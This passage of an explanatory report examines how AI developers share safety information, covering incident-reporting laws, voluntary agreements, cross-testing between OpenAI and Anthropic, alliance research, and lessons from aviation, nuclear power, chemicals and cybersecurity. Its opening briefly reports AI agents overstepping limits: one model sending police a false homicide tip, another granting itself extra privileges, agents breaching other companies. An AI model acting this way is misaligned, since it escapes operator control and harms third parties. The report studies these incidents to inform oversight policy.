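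In another case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so a strict deadline would have shortened only the end of that delay. Better monitoring and logs would have helped more, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened.

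The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. It is unclear whether the demand is legally binding, since a task force cannot create a legal duty just by issuing a statement.

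Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Hoefer, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if its main cause is an attack such as a jailbreak. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

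These definitions cover much of what the Forum's agreement leaves out, since its examples mostly concern attacks on models. The visa applications look like a control incident. The extra privileges that Mythos Preview gave itself would fit the definition too, although it did so during internal use and the practices concern training and testing. Google's reasoning-penalty fault is harder to classify. It could have made a model's misconduct harder to notice, but the model was never going into use, so the fault may not have created a foreseeable risk.

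Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that can't be altered without detection, find the root cause and write a report before the system resumes work. A rival's engineers would need much the same material. But the new reporting channels lead to the three agencies, and Hoefer describes no rule for passing the reports on to other developers.

| Arrangement | What a company reports | Who receives it | What rivals learn |
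|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymous summaries, due yearly from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Federal officials | Not settled |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | The three agencies | No duty to inform them |
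| Forum agreement (voluntary) | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Forum members | Whatever a member chooses to share |

None of the legal duties in the table gets the details of an incident to a rival's engineers. The Forum's arrangement is the only one designed to do that, and sharing under it is voluntary.

### Whether legal duties discourage voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a badly designed reporting duty could weaken voluntary sharing, because companies will limit what they share if taking part in an exchange could expose them to reporting requirements. Under SB 53, a company that searched its records after a rival's warning and found a critical safety incident would have 15 days to report it, a duty it could have avoided by not searching. The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when they are set as if a company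 already knows the root cause.

GovAI argues that narrow reporting duties leave too much to the companies' discretion. The public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI developers, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. GovAI sees this as a sign of important gaps. It recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of cases that are serious enough.

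Part of the disagreement is about definitions. There was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents. If a law defined incidents that broadly, the Forum's concern about a flood of minor reports would be serious. The federal definition of a control near miss is narrower because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk.

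Neither side has direct evidence on whether a broad reporting duty would make AI developers share less. The Forum doesn't identify any warning that a company withheld because of a reporting law. Google and Anthropic both made detailed disclosures in October 2026, when SB 53 and the EU rules already applied, so those duties have not stopped companies from volunteering information. But the duties are narrow, and the disclosures don't show how either company would behave if it had to report every near miss. GovAI's evidence is limited too, because it covers only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed. Nobody knows how many remain secret, though that is also a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure alone.

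The best evidence on this question comes from other industries. The same study compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including the roles of mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats mandatory and voluntary reporting as parts of one system, so governments can use both. A law could require reports of serious incidents and protect voluntary reports of everything else.

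GovAI and the Forum disagree less than their conclusions suggest. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports, and these protections would reduce the legal risk that the Forum worries about. GovAI would also require developers to fix the failures they find, and have governments check the fixes and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The Forum's brief has no comparable way to make a member share an embarrassing fault.

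In the invented example, the benefit of mandatory reporting depends heavily on whether the authority passes the lessons on. Suppose each of the two developers must report its incidents to an authority, at a cost of 1 a year. If the authority tells nobody, each company loses 1 and neither becomes safer, unless the authority acts on the reports in some other way. If it removes the commercial details and passes on a third of the value of a full exchange, each company gains 1.4 from safer operation (a third of 4.2), or 0.4 after the cost of reporting. That is less than the 2.2 each would gain from direct sharing with a leakage cost of 1, but a company that took the benefit while withholding its own reports would be breaking the law.

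## How repeated exchange becomes a routine and why it lapses

In the invented example, each developer gains 2.2 a year from direct sharing when the loss from leakage is 1, but only in years when both share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and neither has publicly reported a second round. Research on alliances in other industries helps explain how a first exchange can become regular and why regular exchanges between competitors often stop.

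### What partners learn about each other

Suppose Anthropic warns OpenAI about a training fault for the first time. Anthropic's engineers don't know whom to call, its lawyers take three weeks to approve the message, and OpenAI's staff can't reproduce the fault because the message leaves out a setting. Anthropic never hears what OpenAI did about the fault. Anthropic sends the second warning straight to the engineer who answered the first, reuses the wording its lawyers approved, and includes the missing setting. By the tenth warning, the process might take a day.

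After repeated exchanges, the two teams know whom to contact, what a useful report contains and what the other company does with it. The last takes longest to learn, because a company has to send something and see what happens. If Anthropic's first warning turned up in OpenAI's sales material, Anthropic would probably not send a second. If OpenAI replied with a variant of the fault that Anthropic had missed, Anthropic would have a reason to send more. Little of this knowledge would help Anthropic deal with Google, which has different staff, systems and lawyers.

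Zollo, Reuer and Singh (2002) argue in *Interorganizational Routines and Performance in Strategic Alliances* that two firms develop and refine interorganizational routines by working together repeatedly. They tested whether such experience matters in 145 biotechnology alliances, distinguishing a firm's experience with the same partner, with the same technology and with alliances in general. They examined how far each alliance added to the firm's knowledge, opened up new ways to grow and met the firm's strategic objectives.

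Only experience with the same partner improved the results. The effect was stronger in alliances without shared equity. Partners who share equity usually have a common board and profit from the same venture, which gives them a way to settle disagreements and a reason to do so. Partners with only a contract depend more on knowing how to work with each other.

Firms tend to return to partners they worked well with before, so it is hard to tell whether good results from repeat alliances in this study came from what the two firms learned or from a good match. Most of these firms were also probably less direct competitors than OpenAI and Anthropic are.

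If the finding carries over, OpenAI's work with METR and the Frontier Model Forum would do little to prepare it for cross-testing with Anthropic. The two companies also have no joint venture to keep them cooperating, although Microsoft has invested in both, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. They would therefore depend heavily on experience with each other, which they can get only by working together. Their first few exchanges would be the least efficient and the easiest to abandon.

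Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose setting up cross-testing costs each company 5, mostly for legal work and adapting software. Running it then costs 1 a year, and the results are worth 3 a year. After one year each company is down 3, and it breaks even only after two and a half years. If the exchange has a chance *s* of surviving from each year to the next, it lasts 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) years on average. Setting it up pays only if

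2 ÷ (1 − *s*) ≥ 5,

so *s* must be at least 60%. A company that expects its partner to lose interest won't pay for the setup, and the exchange then fails for that reason alone. Once both have paid, though, it makes sense to continue for as long as the results are worth more than 1 a year.

### When familiarity stops helping

In a later study, *The Effect of General and Partner-Specific Alliance Experience*, Hoang and Rothaermel (2005) found almost the opposite in 158 joint drug projects between large pharmaceutical companies and biotechnology firms. They counted a project as a success if regulators in the United States or Europe approved the drug for sale, which happened in 63 cases.

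Projects were more likely to succeed if the biotechnology firm had been in many alliances with other companies, although each additional alliance helped less than the one before. The pharmaceutical company's general experience made no clear difference. Projects seemed less likely to succeed if the two firms had worked together before, but this result is weak because the key estimate was only about 1.3 times its standard error. The average pair had formed 0.6 earlier alliances, so the result probably depends on a few pairs with long histories.

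Hoang and Rothaermel suggest several reasons why familiarity might hurt. A partner's knowledge becomes redundant once a firm has learned most of it. The two firms may keep to the methods they set up first and stop looking for better ones. They may also become complacent, which does more harm when technology or regulation is changing.

The two studies measured success differently, which may explain part of the conflict. As Hoang and Rothaermel point out, Zollo and his colleagues relied on the perceptions of one partner in each alliance. Managers may find it easier to work with a familiar partner and rate the alliance more highly, even if no more drugs reach the market. Drug approval is a more objective measure, but it also depends on whether the drug works, which good cooperation cannot change.

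Cross-testing could have the same problem. If Anthropic ran the same tests on every new OpenAI model, OpenAI's staff would learn what the tests look for and might train models to pass them, even without meaning to. Each round would run more smoothly and the scores would improve, but the tests would find fewer problems. The companies could replace half of the tests each time and keep the other half for comparison.

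The studies' findings on general alliance experience also differ, and firm size may be one reason. The pharmaceutical companies had formed about 22 earlier alliances on average, and the biotechnology firms about six. In most small biotechnology firms, one person, often the founder, manages every alliance and remembers what went wrong last time. A large company has to pass such lessons between departments. OpenAI and Anthropic are now large enough to have this problem, which is another reason to have the kind of alliance office that Kale and his colleagues studied.

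### The routine on paper and the routine in use

Signing an agreement does not create a routine. In their 2003 paper *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished people's general idea of a routine (its ostensive aspect) from what particular people do on particular occasions (its performative aspect). For example, everyone at a firm may agree that hiring means attracting, screening and choosing applicants, but no two hires go exactly the same way. Feldman and Pentland also warned against mistaking a written procedure for either aspect, since staff may follow, adapt or ignore it.

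The Frontier Model Forum has mostly described the written terms of its members' agreement, and what members share in practice could be much narrower. If engineers learn that the lawyers approve sharing jailbreaks in a day but take two months over anything else, they may send only jailbreaks, and new colleagues will assume that the agreement covers nothing more. By contrast, the steelmakers von Hippel studied traded know-how for years without any written agreement requiring it.

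People can also change a routine by carrying it out. Suppose a recipient asks which tools a model had during an incident, and the sender includes that information in the next report. Other senders copy the change, and eventually someone adds a field to the form. An exchange between AI developers would need many such changes, because a report format designed for chatbots leaves out much of what matters about an agent.

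A routine that nobody uses soon weakens. In a 1995 study of pizza stores, Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple found that the stores quickly lost the benefit of what they had learned from experience. For cross-testing, the loss could be severe even if the same staff stayed. In 2025 Anthropic learned about the errors its tools made on o3, and OpenAI learned about the errors its grader made on Claude Opus 4, but both companies have since released several newer models. After a gap of two or three years, they would have to redo much of the setup work.

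### How a successful alliance declines

A routine can also lose value while both partners are still using it. Dyer and colleagues warn that trust, repeated ties and assets customized to the partner can all help an alliance at first and lower its performance later. Changes inside or outside the alliance may reduce the value it creates and make the partners compete harder for that value.

Each part of their theory suggests a way that cross-testing could decline, although the theory does not deal with AI. Trust saves effort because a company doesn't have to check everything its partner sends, but after several good rounds, OpenAI might rely on Anthropic's deception tests and let its own become outdated. Software adapted to a partner's models is useful until the partner changes how those models work, and a team that spent months building the software may be slow to replace it. Anthropic might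 also copy OpenAI's best test methods and then have less reason to repeat the exchange, even if neither company had set out to win a learning race.

Dependence on a partner can keep an arrangement going after goodwill ends, as in a commercial dispute in August 2026. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX now owns. SpaceX's Grok models compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed a shutoff on November 12, giving 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest its contract allowed.

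Anthropic had broader grounds to drop Cursor under its own terms, according to State of AI, but had not done so by the end of August. It had been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months. This was a supply contract, not a safety exchange, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep a large customer. But the case fits Dyer and his colleagues' emphasis on interdependence, which OpenAI and Anthropic largely lack.

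### How alliances between competitors end

Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, found that joint ventures in the electronics industry were significantly less likely to survive if the partners also competed outside the agreement. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a surviving venture is to end at each age. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in nearly everything they sell, so the finding suggests that a joint arrangement between them would be fragile.

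The failure rate rose until the middle of a venture's life and then fell. New partners may be reluctant to quit before they have seen any results, and ventures that survive the middle period are probably sounder. A good first year is therefore weak evidence that an exchange will last. The Forum's agreement is less than two years old, but nobody knows whether safety exchanges are most likely to fail at the same age as electronics ventures.

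*The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation* (Park and Ungson, 1997) supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In its sample of 186 joint ventures, those between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms. Partners from the same country are more likely to sell to the same customers, which is why Oxley and Sampson used a shared home country as a sign of rivalry, even though such partners might be expected to understand each other better.

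How such an alliance ends depends partly on what the partners contribute. Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000), in *Learning from competing partners*, compared two kinds of alliance between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. In a scale alliance the partners contribute similar capabilities, as when two carmakers jointly build an engine that both need. In a link alliance they contribute different ones, as when one firm sells its product through another's sales network. Partners were more likely to reorganize a link alliance, and one partner was more likely to take it over, while scale alliances more often continued without material changes. The two kinds were equally likely to shut down.

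Dussauge and his colleagues treat these outcomes as signs of learning. In a link alliance, a firm can pick up the capability it lacked and then want different terms. Cross-testing looks more like a scale alliance, since each company contributes tests and people who know how to run them. That would make a takeover or a struggle over terms less likely, but it doesn't protect against closure. If the exchange continued unchanged, the companies would soon be testing for outdated problems.

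An alliance can also create new competition. Research that Yang describes in *Attacking your partners* found that partners become more likely to compete after high-stakes alliances that explore new knowledge. His example is Volkswagen and Suzuki, which signed an agreement in 2009, fell out within two years and ended up in arbitration. Joint research on a new training method would be closer to these alliances than swapping jailbreaks, which involves much lower stakes.

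The number of partners matters too. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, surveyed Spanish firms about joint ventures that the press had reported between 1986 and 1992. Of the 82 stakes they could analyze, 54 had ended by February 2002. In 24 cases the venture had dissolved. In the other 30, somebody still wanted to own the business, since the firm had either sold its share (25 cases) or bought out its partners (five).

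Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal argue that additional partners make a venture last longer only when all the partners are competitors. A larger group has more conflicts and more free-riding, but if everyone works in the same industry, any one firm also finds it harder to achieve alone what the group achieves together. They think this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether extra partners help. Their sample is small, and only about 13% of their questionnaires produced usable answers.

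By this reasoning, the Forum's six-member agreement should last longer than a contract between two developers. A company that left the Forum's agreement would lose warnings from five others, and those five could continue without it, while an exchange between two companies ends when either one leaves. However, a member that stops contributing is also harder to notice among six, so a large exchange is more likely to continue formally after most of its members have stopped sharing.

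These studies all concern ventures with products, budgets or shared property, which partners usually have to decide to close. A safety exchange can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. For example, the engineer who ran it might change jobs, a launch might delay the next round, and a year later nobody has arranged another.

### The abandoned cross-testing contract of 2026

After the 2025 exercise, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both wanted more collaboration. According to Dataconomy, they hoped to study more subjects, test future models and encourage other developers to do the same. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, says that the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement on cross-testing earlier in 2026.

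Under a deal that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached, each company would have run a series of tests on the other's models for vulnerabilities or possible dangers. Each would have had access through a programming interface to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have guaranteed not to retain the other's data during testing. The talks took place before that year's run of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

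The companies never completed the deal. Ehsan quotes a podcast's summary of the reporting: "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have explained the decision, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

The companies may have worried more about revealing their tests than about leaking other information. When Anthropic runs a private test through OpenAI's interface, the questions pass through OpenAI's systems, and Anthropic has to trust OpenAI to delete them. The proposed terms dealt with much of the risk of other leaks by excluding unreleased models, and the companies had accepted similar exposure in 2025.

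A strict version of the promise not to retain data would have reduced leakage but made it harder for the companies to learn from one round to the next. In 2025 OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes by reading a large sample of Claude's answers. If a tester had to delete such answers soon after each round, it could not recheck them when it found a fault in its grader, or compare them with the next model's answers. The published accounts do not show how strict the promise was.

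Liability may also explain why the deal failed after lawyers became involved. Musk, who had suggested similar cross-testing, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous." Ehsan argues that the first company to accept such tests has a paper trail that others avoid, so he thinks cross-testing cannot stay voluntary. In a contract between two companies, though, both would have a paper trail, and only competitors outside the contract would avoid one.

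Later events also count somewhat against liability as the main reason. Both companies accepted METR as an embedded assessor in the autumn of 2026, even though an assessor's written warning could be as useful to a plaintiff as a competitor's. They may have become more willing to take that risk after the security incidents.

METR does not sell a competing model, so its access is consistent with the third hypothesis, that rivalry ended the talks. Anthropic and OpenAI were closely matched by late 2026. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and gave their best models the same score. Both companies had been heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare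 agreement on safety*). A damaging test result from a competitor would be particularly unwelcome shortly before a listing. But the companies were already fierce competitors in 2025, so rivalry explains the failure only if it had intensified or the new tests were more threatening.

The companies may also have seen the standards body they were planning with Google as an alternative to a contract. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that talks on the body had begun before the alarm over AI safety in September. If the companies expected such a body or outside assessors to do the work, a two-company contract would have looked less worthwhile. Nobody has reported when the contract talks ended, so we can't tell whether the alternative came first.

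The companies' next steps could help distinguish these explanations. If they accepted the same tests from each other once a law kept the results out of court, liability would seem more important. If they let a neutral body run each other's tests, leakage or rivalry would seem more important. If they resumed testing each other directly after both had listed their shares, the timing would suggest rivalry.

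Cross-testing has gained supporters since the talks ended. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. But as of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a new contract or a second round of tests.

### Signs of a working routine

To tell whether developers have a routine, an observer should look at what they do after the first exchange. The table lists signs that would appear in the companies' records, and in some cases in public, with the evidence so far.

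| Sign | What a working routine would show | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Exchanges on a regular schedule, with the next date already set | One round of cross-testing, in 2025; no dates or counts from the Forum |
| Named contacts | Staff responsible on each side, with replacements when they leave | None published |
| A stable format | Reports or tests that allow comparison from one model to the next | A preliminary Forum method for rating cyber jailbreaks |
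| Speed | A shorter delay between finding a fault and sending a warning | None published |
| Response | Recipients tell senders what they found and fixed | General statements about improvements, without specific cases |
| Revision | Changes to the procedure after something goes wrong | Both companies described problems with their 2025 tests, but had no second round in which to fix them |
| Survival | Exchanges continue after an embarrassing result or during a dispute | Forum members were still party to their agreement in June 2026; nothing shows how much they shared |

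Sharing that continues even when it could hurt the company doing it is probably the most informative sign of a routine, because companies can easily keep sharing when little is at stake. Repetition alone is a poorer guide, since a company could report a minor jailbreak every month and withhold everything serious, so an observer would also need to know whether recipients acted on what they received.

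Much of this evidence would be confidential, so a routine could exist without any public signs. An outside assessor with access to the logs could check most of the list without publishing any warning. The logs would be easier to interpret if members had to report every month even when they had found nothing, because silence is otherwise ambiguous. A company could still falsely report that it had found nothing, but an assessor could compare that written report with the company's incident records.

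## Safety sharing between rivals in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and cybersecurity

AI developers have shared safety information for only a few years, but airlines, nuclear plant operators, chemical companies and corporate security teams have done so for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Aviation: reports without names

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and almost flew into a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021). About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach. Their plane hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

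The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the agency collecting reports of their mistakes could also suspend their licenses. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. The FAA still helps pay for the program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

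NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker files a report online or by post. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert an organization that can fix it. They select some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes other details that identify people or companies (NASA, 2016), and destroys the original. The record goes into a database that anyone can search, including competing airlines.

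The returned strip is valuable because it proves that the person filed a report. If the FAA finds that this person broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or a suspension, as long as the violation was accidental, the person reported it within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

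Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to about 8,800 a month in 2023, and the total passed two million. By the end of that year NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports about a hazard is also a poor guide to how common it is, since people choose whether to file.

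More than half of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 concerned airports, air traffic control or navigation, and fewer than a quarter concerned the aircraft. When an airport repaints a marking, every airline that lands there benefits without doing anything. AI developers share much less equipment, so each would usually have to look for a reported fault in its own systems.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has probably lasted because reporting benefits the person who files the report and does not require an airline's permission. It also receives so many reports that a pilot can stay anonymous. A report about training a leading AI model could come from only a handful of companies, and its technical details might identify the team.

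Airlines themselves contribute to a second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which the FAA launched in 2007. Participating airlines send staff reports and the speed, height and many other measurements that their aircraft record throughout a flight to MITRE, a nonprofit research company that analyzes them. An airline can compare its own rate of a problem, such as coming in to land too fast, with the industry average, but it cannot see a named competitor's rate. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone.

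AI developers could pool some figures in the same way, such as how many times per million tasks their agents exceed their permissions. But in such a small industry, it would be harder to hide each developer's figure in an average. If three developers of similar size took part, each could use its own figure to work out the combined rate of the other two.

### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

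In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening to the cooling water but recovered in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the staff had not learned of the earlier near miss, and part of the reactor core melted. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

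Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The 22 members pay most of its budget of about $110 million a year. These details come from INPO's own account of its work as of January 2025, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, has published.

Operators must report problems at their plants to INPO, within six business days for the most urgent cases and 90 days for routine ones. INPO's staff screen the reports and send out lessons that apply widely. Every operator must act on the recommendations in the two highest levels of warning, and inspectors later check whether it has done so. INPO can therefore find out if an operator ignored a warning. The Frontier Model Forum has no published way to do this.

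INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review, traditionally by a team of 18 to 25, and a smaller visit. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and judge the plant against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Many of the inspectors work for other operators. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and it also takes employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. These people learn how other plants solve problems and bring that knowledge back to their own.

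A poor score has consequences for the people who run the company. The inspectors give the results to the chief executive in person. INPO has also told chief executives at closed annual meetings how one another's plants were rated, but in its 2025 account it describes accountability between peers while classing the details of a plant's evaluation as private. The reports also go to an insurer that many of the members jointly own, and the results affect each member's premiums. If an operator still does not improve, INPO can approach its board of directors and may suspend its membership.

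In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry, Rees treats this as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. The title refers to the belief that a serious accident at any plant would endanger every operator's business. US law makes this dependence partly financial. Each reactor site carries $500 million of liability insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

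A similar rule would change the outcome in the example of the two invented AI developers, where a warning returns 1.2 to its sender but costs 2 (1 for sending and 1 for leakage). If each company had to pay 27 of the 100 that the other loses in an incident, a warning would return about 2.0, just enough to make sending it worthwhile. But each company would then bear only 73 of the 100 lost in its own incidents, so it might take less care.

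American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that sudden reactor shutdowns reached record lows for two years before rising again in late 2023. It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more when their plants run without interruption.

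INPO has more influence over plant operators because the NRC can close a plant. Andrew King and Michael Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. INPO normally urges an operator to report a violation itself, but makes sure the NRC finds out if the operator does not.

Nuclear power differs most from AI in how much its firms compete. When the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most US nuclear operators were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set to cover their costs, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Illinois. Some states have since opened their electricity markets to competition, and INPO's members have kept sharing, though they exclude market data and may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage. This suggests that an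 established exchange can survive some competition, but it is poor evidence that close competitors could have built one.

INPO also offers its members a commercial benefit largely unrelated to competition between them. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that INPO wants to show how its focus on safety has positioned utilities and newcomers to profit from the industry's current growth.

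### Chemicals: shared standards without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program also responded to public distrust. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

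In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe how the program worked in its first decade. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The association also held workshops where companies could trade advice. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in the results, signed by their chief executive.

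The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for results. One required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. The codes did not require outside verification. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so.

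King and Lenox tested the program's results using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. If such facilities typically released 100 units, one that released 120 was 20 above the norm. A facility improved only if that gap shrank, so a general decline in pollution did not count as improvement.

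The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, but also to pollute more than similar companies. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but the decline sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members.

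They attribute this to some companies joining for protection. A company with a poor record could point to its membership after an accident, and outsiders had trouble telling it apart from careful members. Other explanations are possible. For example, members may have reported their emissions more honestly. The statistical models also explain only a small part of the variation between companies.

The program may have done better at preventing accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that taking part reduced a plant's likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. Their data also came mostly from the years before outside certification. The two findings are compatible. Companies had a selfish reason to use what they learned about explosions, which destroy their own plants and injure their own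 staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

If AI developers behave the same way, a purely voluntary exchange might work well for faults that damage their own systems or drive away customers. It would work less well for harms that fall mostly on the public, such as help with a biological weapon that nobody can trace to a particular model.

The chemical industry later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, compulsory security program included third-party verification. The trade association later required outside certification of members' management systems, so an auditor could find that a company had no working system for reducing waste, which a self-assessment might have hidden. But certification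 doesn't measure emissions, and a company can follow every procedure and still pollute more than its competitors.

King's research summary for the Tuck School of Business says his work with Lenox helped the program achieve its promise. Neither that summary nor the industry's reply quantifies the effect of certification. To measure it, researchers would have to compare members with similar non-members before and after certification began, as King and Lenox did for the program's launch.

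### Cybersecurity: who contributes and who only reads

Companies in many industries belong to an information sharing and analysis center, which collects warnings about computer attacks. The US government began encouraging industries to set these up in 1998. A bank that spots an attack typically sends its center technical details, such as the address of the attacker's server. The center's staff check the report, remove the bank's name if asked, and send the warning to other members, who can block the address.

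A bank can read these warnings without sending any. *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, a study of the American financial industry's information-sharing center, argues that the center's purpose was seriously undermined by the failure to get members to share. It proposes a new membership policy that includes an insurance option.

The best evidence on individual members comes from Switzerland. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, surveyed the national center's 424 members, all senior security managers, and 262 replied. Sharing is voluntary. When a member posts a threat on the center's message board, others can comment, and those who want more detail arrange to meet in person.

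Members who expected help in return said they shared more often and responded more to other people's warnings. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both, and this link was especially strong for responding. Hoping for a better reputation among members made no clear difference. The survey relies on self-reports from one point in time, so it cannot show that reciprocity caused the sharing. Many members also came from different industries, such as banking, energy and health, and had little commercial reason to hold back.

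The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes technical warnings between computers at federal agencies, companies and the industry centers that join. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, found that the number of warnings rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. One private company supplied 89% of the warnings in the collection open to all participants.

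Meanwhile, the number of participants outside the federal government had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87. The risk of such dependence was already clear in 2022, when a federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million warnings stopped taking part and the yearly total dropped from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. The participants who gave the watchdog feedback found the system useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 it approached.

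A large membership does not guarantee new information either. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) tracked a volunteer group that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic and attracted more than 4,000 members. The group mostly collected warnings already available from the security industry.

If the Frontier Model Forum published only the total number of items its members share, the figure could therefore mislead, because one company might have supplied nearly all of them, or several might have passed on jailbreaks that anyone can find online. The Swiss results also suggest that it should be easy to reply to a warning, since a sender who hears nothing back has less reason to expect help in return.

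### Where AI developers fit

The table compares the four industries with AI developers as of late 2026.

| | Direct competition | Harm from another member's accident | Inspection | Sanctions | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
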